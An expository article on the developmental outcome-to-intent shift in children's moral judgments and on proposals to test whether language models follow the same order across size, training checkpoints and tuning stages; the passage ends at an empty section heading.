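# The shift from judging outcomes to judging intentions, as a test of developmental order in language models

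## What the shift is and how it becomes a test for language models

Young children tend to judge an act by the damage it did, while older children and adults look more to what the person meant to do. Developmental psychologists call this change the outcome-to-intent shift. It is one of the oldest findings about moral development, and it has lately become a possible test for language models. Models come in many sizes, and some developers publish copies saved at intervals during training, so researchers can give the same stories to a series of models and see whether their judgments change in the same order as children's.

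The finding goes back to *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), in which the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget told children pairs of stories and asked which character was naughtier, and why. Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, a textbook chapter, reprints the best-known pair. In one story, a boy called John comes in to dinner. He could not have known that a tray with fifteen cups was on a chair behind the dining-room door. The door hits the tray and all the cups break. In the other, a boy called Henry tries to take some jam from the cupboard while his mother is out. He climbs on a chair but cannot reach the jam, and he knocks over one cup, which breaks.

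Younger children typically said that John was naughtier. Older children picked Henry, who had broken only one cup but was misbehaving when he did it. The Macmillan chapter describes the first answer as typical of children under six, whereas *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* (Margoni and Surian, 2016) gives the younger group as six to seven. It adds that later experiments with simpler tasks found that three-year-olds paid some attention to intention.

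In Piaget's account, a young child takes rules to be facts about the world, like gravity. To the child, a person who says something untrue has lied, whether or not they knew it was untrue, just as a person who trips will fall, careless or not. Adults reinforce this view by giving commands whose reasons the child cannot see. Intentions start to matter once the child cooperates with others, because cooperation requires constantly comparing one's own point of view with theirs. Piaget thought that the processes behind the two moralities follow one another "without, however, constituting definite stages", and that traces of the earlier one survive in adults.

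If the shift is a gradual change of emphasis, a test for it has to measure degree, which a single right-or-wrong answer cannot do. Piaget proposed that the shift is caused by cooperation among people who have to get along, which has no obvious counterpart in learning to predict text. If a model showed the same order as children, the order would have some other cause.

### Separating intention from result

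The cup stories are a poor test because they differ in both the boys' motives and the number of cups broken. Both boys also broke the cups by accident, and Henry's bad motive concerned only the jam. A child who says John is naughtier might be ignoring motives altogether, or might think that breaking fifteen cups is worse than trying to steal some jam.

The usual remedy is to vary intention and result separately, as Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) did in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*. Two kinds of intention crossed with two kinds of result give four versions of one story. A version that appears in *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia* has a woman called Grace putting white powder into a friend's coffee during a visit to a chemical plant:

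- Neutral act: Grace thinks the powder is sugar, and it is sugar. The friend is fine.
- Accidental harm: Grace thinks it is sugar, but it is poison. The friend dies.
- Attempted harm: Grace thinks it is poison, but it is sugar. The friend is fine.
- Intentional harm: Grace knows it is poison, and it is. The friend dies.

The "good" intention here is merely harmless, since Grace only means to sweeten coffee. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, point out that "intent" in this literature also covers states such as foresight, and that "outcome" includes the causal link between the person and the harm, so a bad event that merely happens nearby does not count.

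After each version, the participant rates how wrong Grace's act was, how much blame she deserves, or how much punishment she deserves. Adults give the outcome more weight when they assign punishment than when they judge wrongness, so scores from different questions are not interchangeable.

### The intent share

Suppose two imaginary models rate blame from 0 to 100 for all four versions. Model A gives 10 for the neutral act, 60 for attempted harm, 40 for accidental harm and 90 for intentional harm. Changing only the intention, from harmless to bad, raises the rating by 50 both when nobody gets hurt (from 10 to 60) and when somebody does (from 40 to 90). The intent weight is the average of these two increases, 50. Changing only the result raises the rating by 30 in both cases, so the outcome weight is 30. The intent share is the intent weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is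 50 / 80, or 0.625.

Model B gives 10, 30, 70 and 90, so its intent weight is 20, its outcome weight is 60 and its intent share is 0.25. Model B answers more like the younger children in Piaget's interviews, and Model A more like the older ones.

Model B could then become more lenient about accidents, with its rating for accidental harm dropping from 70 to 30, or stricter about attempts, with its rating for attempted harm rising from 30 to 70.

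| | Neutral | Attempted | Accidental | Intentional | Intent weight | Outcome weight | Intent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 60 | 40 | 90 | 50 | 30 | 0.625 |
| Model B | 10 | 30 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Model B, lenient about accidents | 10 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Model B, strict about attempts | 10 | 70 | 70 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 0.5 |

The two changed models have identical weights and an identical share, though one of them forgives accidents and the other does not. A little algebra explains why. The two weights always add up to the gap between the intentional and the neutral rating, and the share reduces to

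intent share = ½ + (attempted − accidental) / (2 × (intentional − neutral)).

The formula uses only the difference between the attempted and accidental ratings, and a change in either rating can change that difference. Anyone who reports a rising share should therefore also report the two ratings separately, especially because Cushman and colleagues found that the two need not change together in children.

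The intent share is also unreliable when its denominator, the sum of the two weights, is small. A model whose ratings hardly change between stories might give 48, 51, 49 and 52. Its weights would be 3 for intent and 1 for outcome, for an intent share of 0.75, which is higher than Model A's. Small or barely trained models are likely to produce such flat ratings, and their intent share is mostly noise, so reports of the share need to include the raw weights.

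*Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* reports adults' average ratings of how permissible an act was, with higher numbers meaning more permissible: 5.86 for neutral acts, 3.48 for accidents, 2.32 for failed attempts and 1.29 for successful harm. The same arithmetic, with the sign reversed, gives an intent weight of about 2.87, an outcome weight of about 1.71 and a share of roughly 0.63, very close to Model A's. The adult ratings are less regular than Model A's, though, because a bad result lowered the rating by 2.38 points when the intention was harmless but by only 1.03 when it was already bad. The averaged weights don't show this difference, so a model could match the adult share without reproducing it.

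### The false-belief task

To excuse Grace for the poisoned coffee, a reader has to remember that she thought the powder was sugar. This requires theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or explain what people do. The standard test of it in children is the false-belief task. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) describe the classic version in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child is asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back.

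The right answer is the cupboard, because that is where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. Four- and five-year-olds often get this right. Many three-year-olds get it wrong in a consistent way, by saying that Maxi will go to the drawer, where the chocolate really is. The task works because Maxi's belief and reality lead to different answers, so a child who considers only the chocolate's real location will answer incorrectly.

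Grace's four stories have the same structure. Grace is right about the powder in the neutral and intentional versions and mistaken in the accidental and attempted ones. A reader who keeps track of the powder but forgets what Grace believes will rate the attempted version like the neutral one (say, 10 each) and the accidental version like the intentional one (say, 90 each), so the intent share will be exactly zero. This is the simplest reason to expect belief tracking and blame to be connected.

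The connection between false-belief understanding and judging by intention is looser than that suggests. The Maxi story doesn't state what Maxi believes, so the child has to infer it from Maxi's absence. Blame stories usually state the belief, so the reader doesn't have to infer it. In a story from *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms*, Matilda sees a child about to dive into the shallow end of a swimming pool, and the text states that a label has led Matilda to believe it is the deep end. Some stories involve no false belief at all. Cushman and colleagues told children about a boy who throws a ball at a mirror to break it but misses, and the ball lands in the bin where it belongs. Skill at false-belief tasks should help with the poison story and much less with the ball story, so a study that pools the two kinds will make any link harder to detect.

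Language models are usually given the task as an unfinished passage. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) uses one in which David stores some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. David returns, and the text breaks off at "David goes to get the wine from the". The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to "garage" and to "fridge" as the next word, divide the first by the second, and take the base-2 logarithm. If "garage" had a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.15, the result would be 1. For this passage, any result above zero counts as correct. In a matching passage, David watches the wine being moved, so the correct answer is "fridge". Without this control, a model that always favoured the original location would pass every false-belief item without tracking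 anyone's beliefs.

### What could stand in for a child's age

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the words that come next in the training text more probable. Instruction tuning continues the training on example requests paired with suitable answers, after which the model responds to a question instead of extending it. Preference training then makes the model more likely to give answers that people, or systems standing in for people, rate above the alternatives. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point during this training.

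Checkpoints make a developmental study possible, but only a few model families offer many of them. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) describes Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and 144 intermediate checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints for OLMo 2, another open family. They cover the base model with 7 billion parameters from step 1,000 to step 928,646, as well as the later tuning. Researchers can order such models by size, amount of training, or training stage. Any of these could replace age as the developmental axis, but each is a poor fit in some respect.

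Model size is the easiest substitute for age, since it requires only a set of finished models. *CogLM* (2024), a test battery based on Piaget's theory of cognitive development, took this approach and reported that scores depended on the number of parameters and the training objective, and that advanced models such as GPT-4 performed like twenty-year-olds. But a small model has completed its own training, often on the same text as a large one, and will never develop into the large one. Comparing models by size is therefore more like comparing adults of differing ability than watching one child grow up.

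Amount of training is a closer match to child development, because it follows a single network through time. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories*, explain why the two still differ. Models process orders of magnitude more words than a child hears, and they have no senses or body. A checkpoint in effect reflects the data seen up to that point, so an apparent developmental order may only be the order in which the data arrived. Moral judgment raises a further problem, because most of the text comes from adults, who already care about intentions. A child may have to outgrow a focus on damage, but nothing obvious in such text would give a model that focus in the first place.

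Training stage is the least like growing up. Instruction tuning and preference training are short compared with pretraining, and they aim at particular kinds of answers. If raters in preference training favor responses that forgive honest mistakes, the intent share will rise because training rewarded those responses, much as a pupil can learn the approved answer from a teacher. Outsiders can rarely check this for commercial models because, as Shah and Varma note, the companies say little about their tuning methods.

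The three axes are also hard to study separately. Rivière and colleagues found that false-belief accuracy depended on size and amount of training together, with neither sufficient alone, so a study that varies one while the other is too low may show no development. Comparing an old commercial model with its successor is nearly useless for identifying the cause of a difference, because size, data and tuning typically all change at once.

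The childhood pattern can still be used as a yardstick. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies human theories of blame to models, using them to choose which variables to alter and to predict the direction of change. As the paper notes, this does not require assuming that models have human cognitive processes.

### Three predictions

If models do repeat the childhood order, three things should follow:

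1. The intent share rises along the developmental axis.
2. Belief tracking comes before intent-sensitive blame, so that a model passes false-belief tasks before its blame ratings respond much to intention.
3. Models that do better on false-belief tasks show more intent-sensitive blame.

Any of these can hold while the others fail, though people easily confuse them. For example, a model could learn from its training text that the word "accidentally" tends to go with forgiveness. As that association got stronger, the model's intent share would rise, even if the model didn't track beliefs and still wrongly predicted that Maxi would look in the drawer.

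A model could also start passing false-belief tests midway through training and start responding to intention in its blame judgments some time later, in the same order as children, while its sensitivity to outcomes grows at the same rate. If the intent weight rises from 5 to 50 and the outcome weight from 3 to 30, the intent share stays at 0.625.

A correlation across models is the easiest of the three to find and probably the least informative. Larger models are better at most things, so two abilities that both improve with size will correlate even if neither uses the other. The correlation can also disappear if every finished model passes nearly all the false-belief items, because there are then no differences left to correlate with blame, whatever happened during training. A correlation also doesn't show which ability influences the other. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) gives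 the natural reason to expect a link, which is that a model able to infer beliefs and desires is better placed to judge as people do. But it also notes that in people the influence runs both ways. When people judge an outcome morally impermissible, they become more ready to assume that the person who caused it did so on purpose.

Which ability appears to come first in a model depends on how hard the two tests are. Pairing an easy false-belief task with a demanding blame task will produce the predicted sequence almost automatically, and swapping the difficulty could reverse it. Even in children, some of the sequence varies across cultures. According to the OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, Western preschoolers usually understand that two people can hold different beliefs before they understand that a person can be ignorant of something, while children in China, Japan and Singapore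 learn these in the opposite order. In the Western sequence, false belief comes after both.

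## Experiments on how children's judgments change with age

Testing whether a model repeats the childhood order requires knowing that order, and psychologists still disagree about parts of it. The most detailed account comes from the 2013 experiment by Cushman and colleagues, who tested 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston.

Each child heard two illustrated stories with the same setting, one about an accident and one about a failed attempt. In the paint stories, for example, one girl spills paint because the can slips out of her hand, and another girl tries to spill it but the lid stays on. After each story, the experimenter checked that the child had understood it by asking whether the character wanted the bad thing to happen and whether it happened. The experimenter then asked two yes-or-no questions, whether the character should be punished and whether the character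 was a bad, naughty boy or girl. The researchers dropped answers about stories the child had misunderstood, which removed 28% of the answers from four-year-olds but only 2% from eight-year-olds.

Even the four-year-olds responded to both intention and result. They condemned the character 59% of the time for accidents and 45% of the time for failed attempts. Another group of four-year-olds, who heard unambiguous versions of one story, condemned deliberate harm 90% of the time and harmless behaviour 17% of the time. These four figures give an intent weight of about 30 points, an outcome weight of about 44 and an intent share of about 0.40. The share is rough because it combines two groups, but it is well above zero.

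Between the ages of four and eight, condemnation of accidents fell by about 40 percentage points, and condemnation of failed attempts rose by about 20. These figures combine the first and second stories each child heard, which show different patterns. The table gives the correlation between age and condemnation, from −1 to 1, where a negative number means older children condemned less.

| | Accident | Failed attempt |
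|---|---|---|
| First story heard | −0.40 | 0.03 |
| Second story heard | −0.10 | 0.43 |

In the first story children heard, age changed only their judgment of accidents. About 70% of children condemned the failed attempt, whether they were four or eight. In the second story, the pattern reversed. Cushman and colleagues trusted the first story's results more, because a child's answer to the second story may depend on a comparison with the first. Three earlier studies had also found a change only for accidents.

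They explain the reversal by proposing that judging one story draws a child's attention to a particular feature, which the child then looks for in the next. A young child who has just condemned an accident because of the damage finds no damage in the failed attempt and judges the character leniently. An older child who has just excused an accident because nobody meant it looks for intention in the failed attempt and condemns it more readily. They devised this explanation after seeing the reversal, so the reversal can't count as evidence for it.

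### The two-process model

Cushman and colleagues interpret the results with a two-process model first developed for adults. One process starts from a bad result and identifies who caused it. The other assesses what that person wanted and believed. The processes conflict when someone causes harm by accident, but not when someone tries to cause harm and fails, because the first process starts only if harm has occurred. This would explain why accidents are harder to judge than failed attempts, and why judgments of accidents change more with age.

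Some of the evidence from adults is hard to explain with a single process. Suppose someone shoots at a victim and misses. Adults assign the shooter less blame and punishment if lightning then kills the victim than if the victim survives. On the two-process model, the death leads people to look for its cause, which draws their attention to the lightning and away from the shooter. The model also explains why adults give outcomes more weight when they decide on punishment than when they judge wrongness. If two nannies each leave a baby in a hot car and only one baby dies, adults tend to call the two acts equally wrong but punish the nanny whose baby died much more.

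The children showed the same difference. In their first answers, 53% said that a character who caused an accident should be punished, but only 34% called that character naughty. For failed attempts, 77% called the character naughty and 56% said the character should be punished. Adding the two differences gives a combined gap that measures how far children separate the two questions. There was no gap at age four, but it was 26 points at five, 36 at six, 42 at seven and 46 at eight.

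Improvement in theory of mind, the understanding of other minds, should not produce this gap on its own. A child needs to know what the character wanted in order to answer either question well, so both answers should improve together. Cushman and colleagues accept that theory of mind contributes to the shift, as does executive function, the set of skills used to control attention and hold back a first response. But they conclude that children also acquire a new concept of wrongness, based on what a person meant to do.

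Most four-year-olds condemn failed attempts, which is puzzling if they don't yet have that concept. Cushman and colleagues suggest that young children react to certain acts as bad in themselves, so trying to push someone seems bad whether or not the person falls. This reaction is enough for a child to condemn an attempt but not to excuse an accident, which requires treating the absence of a bad intention as a reason. The evidence for such a reaction is mixed. In one study young children mostly accepted hitting an animal that likes being hit, but in another they mostly thought it wrong to hit a person who cannot feel hurt. A language model could similarly react to words such as "push" or "poison", so condemning failed attempts is weaker evidence of intent-based judgment than forgiving accidents.

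### Does wrongness come first?

The constraint hypothesis adds to the two-process model the claim that children first stop judging accidents to be wrong, and that this new judgment then limits how much punishment they think an accident deserves. The alternative, which Cushman and colleagues call the parallel hypothesis, is that both judgments shift together because of some general improvement, such as better theory of mind.

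They tested this with a mediation analysis. If older children punish accidents less because they no longer consider them naughty, age should stop predicting punishment once the analysis holds naughtiness judgments constant. Across all trials, naughtiness judgments accounted for 98% of the link between age and punishment, while punishment judgments accounted for only 27% of the link between age and naughtiness. For first stories alone, the figures were 75% and 28%.

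These percentages are less decisive than they look, partly because each child took part only once, so the mediation analysis can't show that any child changed one judgment before the other. The imbalance also arises largely because naughtiness judgments changed more steeply with age than punishment judgments did, and age predicted them better. In a linear analysis with fairly weak age effects, the ratio between the two percentages is roughly the square of the ratio between the two age effects. The test statistics for age across all trials were 4.45 for naughtiness and 2.29 for punishment, a ratio of about 1.9. Its square is about 3.8, close to the observed ratio of 3.6 (98 to 27). For first stories, the same calculation gives 2.1, against an observed 2.7.

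The order of the questions is better evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. When the punishment question came first, 52% of children said that the character who caused an accident should be punished, compared with 30% when it came after the naughtiness question. The naughtiness answers barely depended on the order (27% when that question came first and 24% when it came second). The effect appeared in children aged five and over but not in four-year-olds, as the constraint hypothesis predicts.

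### Changing the question

Two studies by Philip Zelazo, Charles Helwig and colleagues are among the best-known evidence that children judge by outcome. In the first, from 1996, a girl wants to stroke an imaginary animal called a dax but hits it by mistake, and another girl wants to hit it but strokes it. In the second, from 2001, a boy wants to give his friend a puppy, but because of a shopkeeper's mistake the box contains a tarantula. Another boy wants to give a tarantula but gives a puppy. About 81% of the children in the first study and 69% in the second judged acceptability by outcome alone, and no child in either judged it by intention alone.

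The adults in these studies answered in much the same way, which suggests a problem with the test. On a scale from 1 (really, really bad) to 5 (really, really good), they gave an average rating of 4.83 when the boy had tried to scare his friend and 1.75 when he had tried to please him. The question was "Is it okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy?", and the sensible answer is yes even if Kevin meant to give Rob a spider.

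In 2016 Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew repeated the two studies with 138 children and 31 adults in Britain (*The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording*). Each participant heard four stories. The researchers asked the original question about two of the stories and a question about the character in the other two: "Is Kevin good, bad or just okay?" They also removed a line saying whether the character was nasty or nice, because it gave away the answer to the new question. Removing it should have made intentions less noticeable, and so worked against the result they expected. The table shows the percentage of judgments that followed the outcome.

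| Age | Acceptability, original question | Acceptability, reworded question | Punishment, after reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 96.7 | 45.9 | 44.7 |
| 5–6 | 94.6 | 29.4 | 47.1 |
| 7–8 | 95.3 | 15.6 | 30.2 |
| Adults | 98.5 | 12.1 | 19.0 |

When asked the original question, people of every age judge by outcome, so their answers show no change with age. When asked the reworded question, the youngest children are about evenly divided between intention and outcome, and children from age five or six judge mainly by intention. Judgments therefore still shift from outcome to intention, but the youngest children's judgments are more mature than the older studies implied.

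Within an age group, a child who gave one intention-based answer to the reworded question was no more likely than others to give a second. Individual children therefore waver between judging by outcome and judging by intention, and older children judge by intention more often. The group averages don't come from mixing children who have made the shift with children who haven't.

In the table, punishment lags behind acceptability at ages five to eight but not at four to five, much as in Boston. But Nobes and colleagues also report two results that don't fit the two-process model. Participants were no more likely to judge accidents by outcome than failed attempts. In a companion study, punishment judgments were more intention-based when the punishment question came first, the opposite of the order effect in Boston. Both laboratories have therefore found that punishment lags behind wrongness,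 but the evidence that one judgment limits the other is in dispute.

Wording also can't explain every outcome-based answer. Both Piaget and Cushman and his colleagues asked whether the child in the story was naughty, which is a question about the person, and young children still gave weight to the damage. The stories may be part of the reason. In the tarantula story, the boy falsely believes there is a puppy in the box. A four-year-old who can't follow this may think the boy gave his friend a tarantula on purpose, and would then be judging by intention but getting the intention wrong.

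### Carelessness as an explanation

Children who condemn accidents may also be judging carelessness. The boy with the tarantula, for example, could have looked in the box. Because people tend to infer carelessness from a bad result, a judgment based on carelessness will vary with the result and look outcome-based. Nobes and several colleagues have developed this explanation, called the negligence account, since 2009.

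In 2017 Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt, in *The Development of Intention-Based Morality*, tested it in two experiments that kept the reworded question. The first had 75 participants. Just before asking for a judgment, interviewers asked what the character had tried to do and corrected any wrong answers. In the second, with 99 participants, the stories and pictures also showed the character taking care. For instance, the girl with the dax now held it carefully to avoid hurting it.

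Participants in the 2016 study had punished failed attempts 0.33 points more than accidents on a scale from 0 to 2. The difference grew to 0.58 when interviewers drew attention to intentions and to 0.78 when the character was also careful. Five- and six-year-olds then distinguished accidents from attempts as clearly as adults did when assigning punishment. Neither addition reliably changed judgments of acceptability.

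The increase from 0.33 to 0.78 is well supported, but the part attributed to carefulness, from 0.58 to 0.78, could be due to chance (p = 0.107). One reason may be that some children didn't take in that the character had been careful. About a third of four- to six-year-olds said the character had been careless immediately after hearing the opposite.

Cushman and colleagues had already objected to an earlier version of this evidence, a 2009 study by Nobes and colleagues. In that study, the careless girl drops a puppy because she is holding it with one hand, while the careful girl drops it because it jumps. The jump is an outside cause, so children who excused the careful girl may have been deciding who caused the fall. This objection is weaker against the 2017 experiments, where the dax jumps up in both versions, but the effect of carefulness is also less certain in those experiments.

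An age difference remained after all these changes. Adults still separated accidents from attempts more clearly than every group of children when judging acceptability, and the youngest children lagged on punishment too. The added information had about the same effect at every age, so it can't explain the age difference. Nobes and colleagues accept what they call a weak form of the shift, in which children rely on outcomes more than adults do but don't judge mainly by them. Some of this difference may come from misunderstanding, since about a quarter of the youngest children's outcome-based punishments in the first experiment came with a mistaken report of what the character had wanted.

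They also argue that their results contradict the idea that judgments of wrongness change first, because children's punishment judgments reached the adult level before their acceptability judgments did. But children can reach the adult level more easily on punishment if adults also punish partly by outcome. The acceptability scale also had a noncommittal midpoint, "okay", which the punishment scale lacked.

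### Why adults still respond to outcomes

In a story that Mark Alicke and Teresa Davis used in 1989, a man called Garmess comes home, hears noises upstairs, fetches his gun and shoots at a moving shadow in his daughter's room. When the dead man was a burglar, participants gave Garmess an average of 3.61 out of 10 for blame and 2.53 for punishment. When he was an innocent family friend, the averages were 5.78 and 4.53. Garmess knew and did the same things in both versions. Philosophers call it moral luck when people judge a person partly by things outside that person's control.

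Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) extend the negligence account to such cases in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*. They propose that people judge accidents largely by how negligent the person who caused them was, tend to assume negligence when a story doesn't mention it, and assume more of it when the result is worse. An innocent victim would then make Garmess seem more reckless, and therefore more to blame.

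The first experiment gave 300 people versions in which Garmess had a gun or a baseball bat and killed a burglar or a friend. Neither the weapon nor the victim's identity had much effect on judgments, but people who considered Garmess more negligent judged him more harshly. The second experiment, with 241 people, used stronger contrasts: Garmess was either armed or unarmed, and the suspected intruder was either harmed or unharmed. Outcome now had a strong, direct effect on punishment. It affected judgments of blame and wrongness mainly through perceived negligence.

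This result supports a central part of the two-process model, since punishment depended on the harm itself. The findings on blame are harder to interpret, because participants' ratings of negligence may not have caused their verdicts. Alicke's theory is that people first react to a bad outcome and then describe the person as careless to justify the reaction, which would produce the same correlation.

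The effect of outcomes on judgments varies considerably. A meta-analysis that Nobes and colleagues cite found an average correlation of only 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame. In a 2013 experiment, however, adults' judgments became outcome-based when a demanding task kept them busy. Judgments also vary by culture. On the Yasawa Islands in Fiji, people judged accidental harm more severely than failed attempts to harm. They may care more about outcomes, or they may be stricter about clumsiness, since in one story a man trips at a party and hits a seated guest in the face. The children in the Boston and British studies were growing up in places where adults tend to excuse accidents, so their shift toward judging intentions may partly come from learning the local standard.

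### Infants and the U-shaped account

Infants may take intention into account before the age at which most of these studies begin. In a 2013 experiment by Kiley Hamlin, eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that had tried to help another puppet over one that had tried to hinder it, and didn't prefer a successful helper to one that had failed. *Social Evaluation of Intentional, Truly Accidental, and Negligently Accidental Helpers and Harmers* (2017) reports that ten-month-olds also took intention into account for accidents, unless the accident came from negligence. In three experiments in Woo (2022), *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, 15-month-olds evaluated agents with mistaken beliefs by what the agents intended.

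Margoni and Surian combine such findings with the studies of older children and describe a U-shaped course, in which infants respond to intention, preschoolers to outcome, and older children to intention again. They think the concern with intentions is there throughout, but preschoolers can't always express it. They find it implausible that children would acquire this concern, lose it and then acquire it again. An infant only has to look or reach, whereas a preschooler has to answer a question while holding back a reaction to the damage. This explanation fits a 2016 study in which training that included advice not to focus too much on the consequences led five- to eight-year-olds to judge much as adults do.

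The evidence from infants is uncertain. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated Hamlin's original experiment on helpers and hinderers with her detailed advice, and half of the 32 infants reached for the helper. A coordinated replication in 37 laboratories, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), didn't find the expected preference either. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, caution that this result could reflect the phenomenon itself, the procedure or something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

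Woo cites a meta-analysis that did find a preference for helpers, along with 13 later studies that support it. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a successful replication that measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for. But if a plain preference for helpers is this hard to reproduce, the subtler finding that infants disregard whether the help succeeded needs more support before we can base a developmental curve on it.

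The dip in the preschool years is also doubtful. Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin (2018), in *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, showed 195 three- and four-year-olds a puppet show designed for infants and asked which puppet was nicer and which should be punished. The children judged by intention, whatever the outcome, so having to answer a question can't be all that keeps preschoolers from judging this way.

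Hilton and Kuhlmeier (2019), in *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation*, point instead to how a study presents its events. A puppet show lets children see intentions in movements and reactions, whereas a child who hears a story has to infer the intention from words and remember it. Small features of the story can then change the child's answer. In one study they review, three-year-olds tended to judge by whichever bad thing the story mentioned first, the intention or the outcome. The spoken stories are more relevant to a comparison with language models, because a text-only model also has only words to work from.

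### What a model would have to reproduce

Children shift gradually from judging outcomes to judging intentions. Four-year-olds already give intention substantial weight, and answers within a single age group are still mixed years later. A model that went from ignoring intention completely to judging by intention alone within a few checkpoints would also move from outcome to intent, but more abruptly than children do.

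When a model sees each story separately, its condemnation of accidental harm should fall along the developmental axis, while its condemnation of attempted harm should start high and change little. Putting both stories in one prompt could produce the opposite result, as adding the second story did in the Boston experiment. Wrongness judgments should become intent-based before punishment judgments do, though this is the least certain part of the pattern. The order of the questions affects people's answers, so a fair test would ask the model about wrongness and punishment separately.

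The mature answer depends on how the question is worded. Nearly all adults judge by outcome when asked whether it is okay to hit the dax, so a model that does the same is not behaving like a young child. Adults also still punish people more when the result is worse, so a model whose punishment judgments ignored results altogether would have shifted further than adults do.

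## Studies linking false-belief understanding to blame in children

Children start to pass false-belief tasks at four or five, around the age when they start to forgive accidents. One ability may contribute to the other, but children improve at many things between four and eight, so the timing alone is weak evidence. Researchers have therefore tested whether children who understand false beliefs are more lenient than those who don't toward people who cause harm through ignorance.

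In *The accidental transgressor*, Killen, Mulvey and colleagues (2011) told children about a boy who throws away a paper bag while helping his teacher clear the tables, not knowing that another child's cupcake is inside. The 162 children, aged about 3.5, 5.5 or 7.5 years, also took a separate false-belief task. Those who failed it were more likely to think the boy had bad intentions. In a second experiment, with 46 children, those who failed also found it more acceptable to punish him.

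Part of this link comes from the questions themselves. To measure intention, the researchers asked whether the boy thought he was doing something all right. A child who believes the boy knew about the cupcake will naturally say no, so the question partly measures false-belief understanding again. The punishment question doesn't have this problem, but its result comes from the smaller experiment.

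The story also doesn't state the boy's intention, so children have to assume that he wouldn't have thrown the cupcake away on purpose. Many five-year-olds probably do. Proft, Waddington and Köymen (2025) showed 216 five-year-olds mishaps caused by a character with a blank face. In two of the three studies, the children concluded that the mishaps were accidents, and in the other they were evenly divided. It is less clear whether three-year-olds make the same assumption.

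Children understood the boy's mistake before they judged him as adults would. Most five-year-olds knew what he believed was in the bag, but on average they rated his intention as neutral. Children did not give high positive ratings until they were seven or eight.

### Varying belief and intention separately

In *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children* (2022), Ochoa, Rodini and Moses addressed both weaknesses of the cupcake story by stating the intention and varying it separately from the belief. They told four stories to each of 64 four- and five-year-olds. In one, Bobby finds a kitten in a bucket and a skunk in a bin. Half the children hear him say he wants to make Jacob happy, and the other half hear him say he wants to upset Jacob. Bobby leaves, and the animals swap places. In the true-belief version he returns in time to see the swap, but in the false-belief version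 he returns too late, so a kind Bobby gives Jacob the skunk and a spiteful Bobby gives him the kitten.

When Bobby knew about the swap, even children who failed the false-belief questions rated the kind Bobby as nicer and more deserving of a treat, though five-year-olds who passed were more likely than the others to punish the spiteful one. The groups' ratings of how nice he was differed only when he was mistaken. The table gives odds ratios for the false-belief stories in this study and in a simpler second study, which had 109 children, a single box and no true-belief stories. Each ratio is the odds of a kinder rating when the character meant well divided by the odds when the character meant harm, so 1 means that intention made no difference.

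| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Failed at least one belief question | 0.61 | 1.91 |
| Four-year-olds who passed both | 4.23 | 32.3 |
| Five-year-olds who passed both | 135 | 472 |

In the first study, only the five-year-olds who passed both questions reliably took intention into account. In the second study, the four-year-olds who passed did so too. The effect sizes are very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the figure of 472 that runs from 13 to almost 17,000. The results establish that passing is associated with using intention, but give little indication of how strong the association is.

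The results for punishment were different, because in the false-belief stories no group of children in either study chose according to the character's intention, whether or not they had understood the mistake. The children could give the character a time-out, a treat or nothing. Adults did choose according to intention, with an odds ratio of about 21. The order of the questions may have contributed to the children's results, because the researchers always asked what was really in the box before asking about punishment, which drew attention to the outcome.

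The children's reasons help explain how failing the belief question affects their verdicts. When children who had failed explained their choice by what the character wanted or knew, only 42% of those explanations fitted the story, compared with 85% among children who had passed. Some thought the kind character knew about the skunk, inferred a bad intention and recommended punishment. Their verdicts matched the outcome, but they had reached them by reasoning incorrectly about the character's mind.

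Bobby says what he wants, so a child could call him nice or mean by remembering that sentence, without considering what he believes. The children who failed the belief questions didn't manage this, although they used the same kind of sentence well in the true-belief stories. They may have been confused to hear Bobby promise something pleasant and then, as they saw it, knowingly hand over a skunk. A language model might rely on the sentence alone, in which case the story would test its belief tracking less strictly than a child's.

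A second-order belief is a belief about another belief, such as what John thinks Mary thinks. According to *All for One*, children generally master first-order beliefs at around five, while second-order reasoning keeps developing through childhood and adolescence. Fu, Xiao, Killen and Lee (2014) studied how second-order reasoning relates to moral judgment. Gvozdic, Moutier and colleagues (2016), in *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training*, list that study among those that found a link between theory of mind and judging by intention. Second-order reasoning could help explain why children's judgments keep changing after they pass the standard task. But excusing the boy with the paper bag requires only a first-order belief, so a link with second-order tasks might equally reflect general reasoning ability.

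### Why ignorance is harder to excuse than clumsiness

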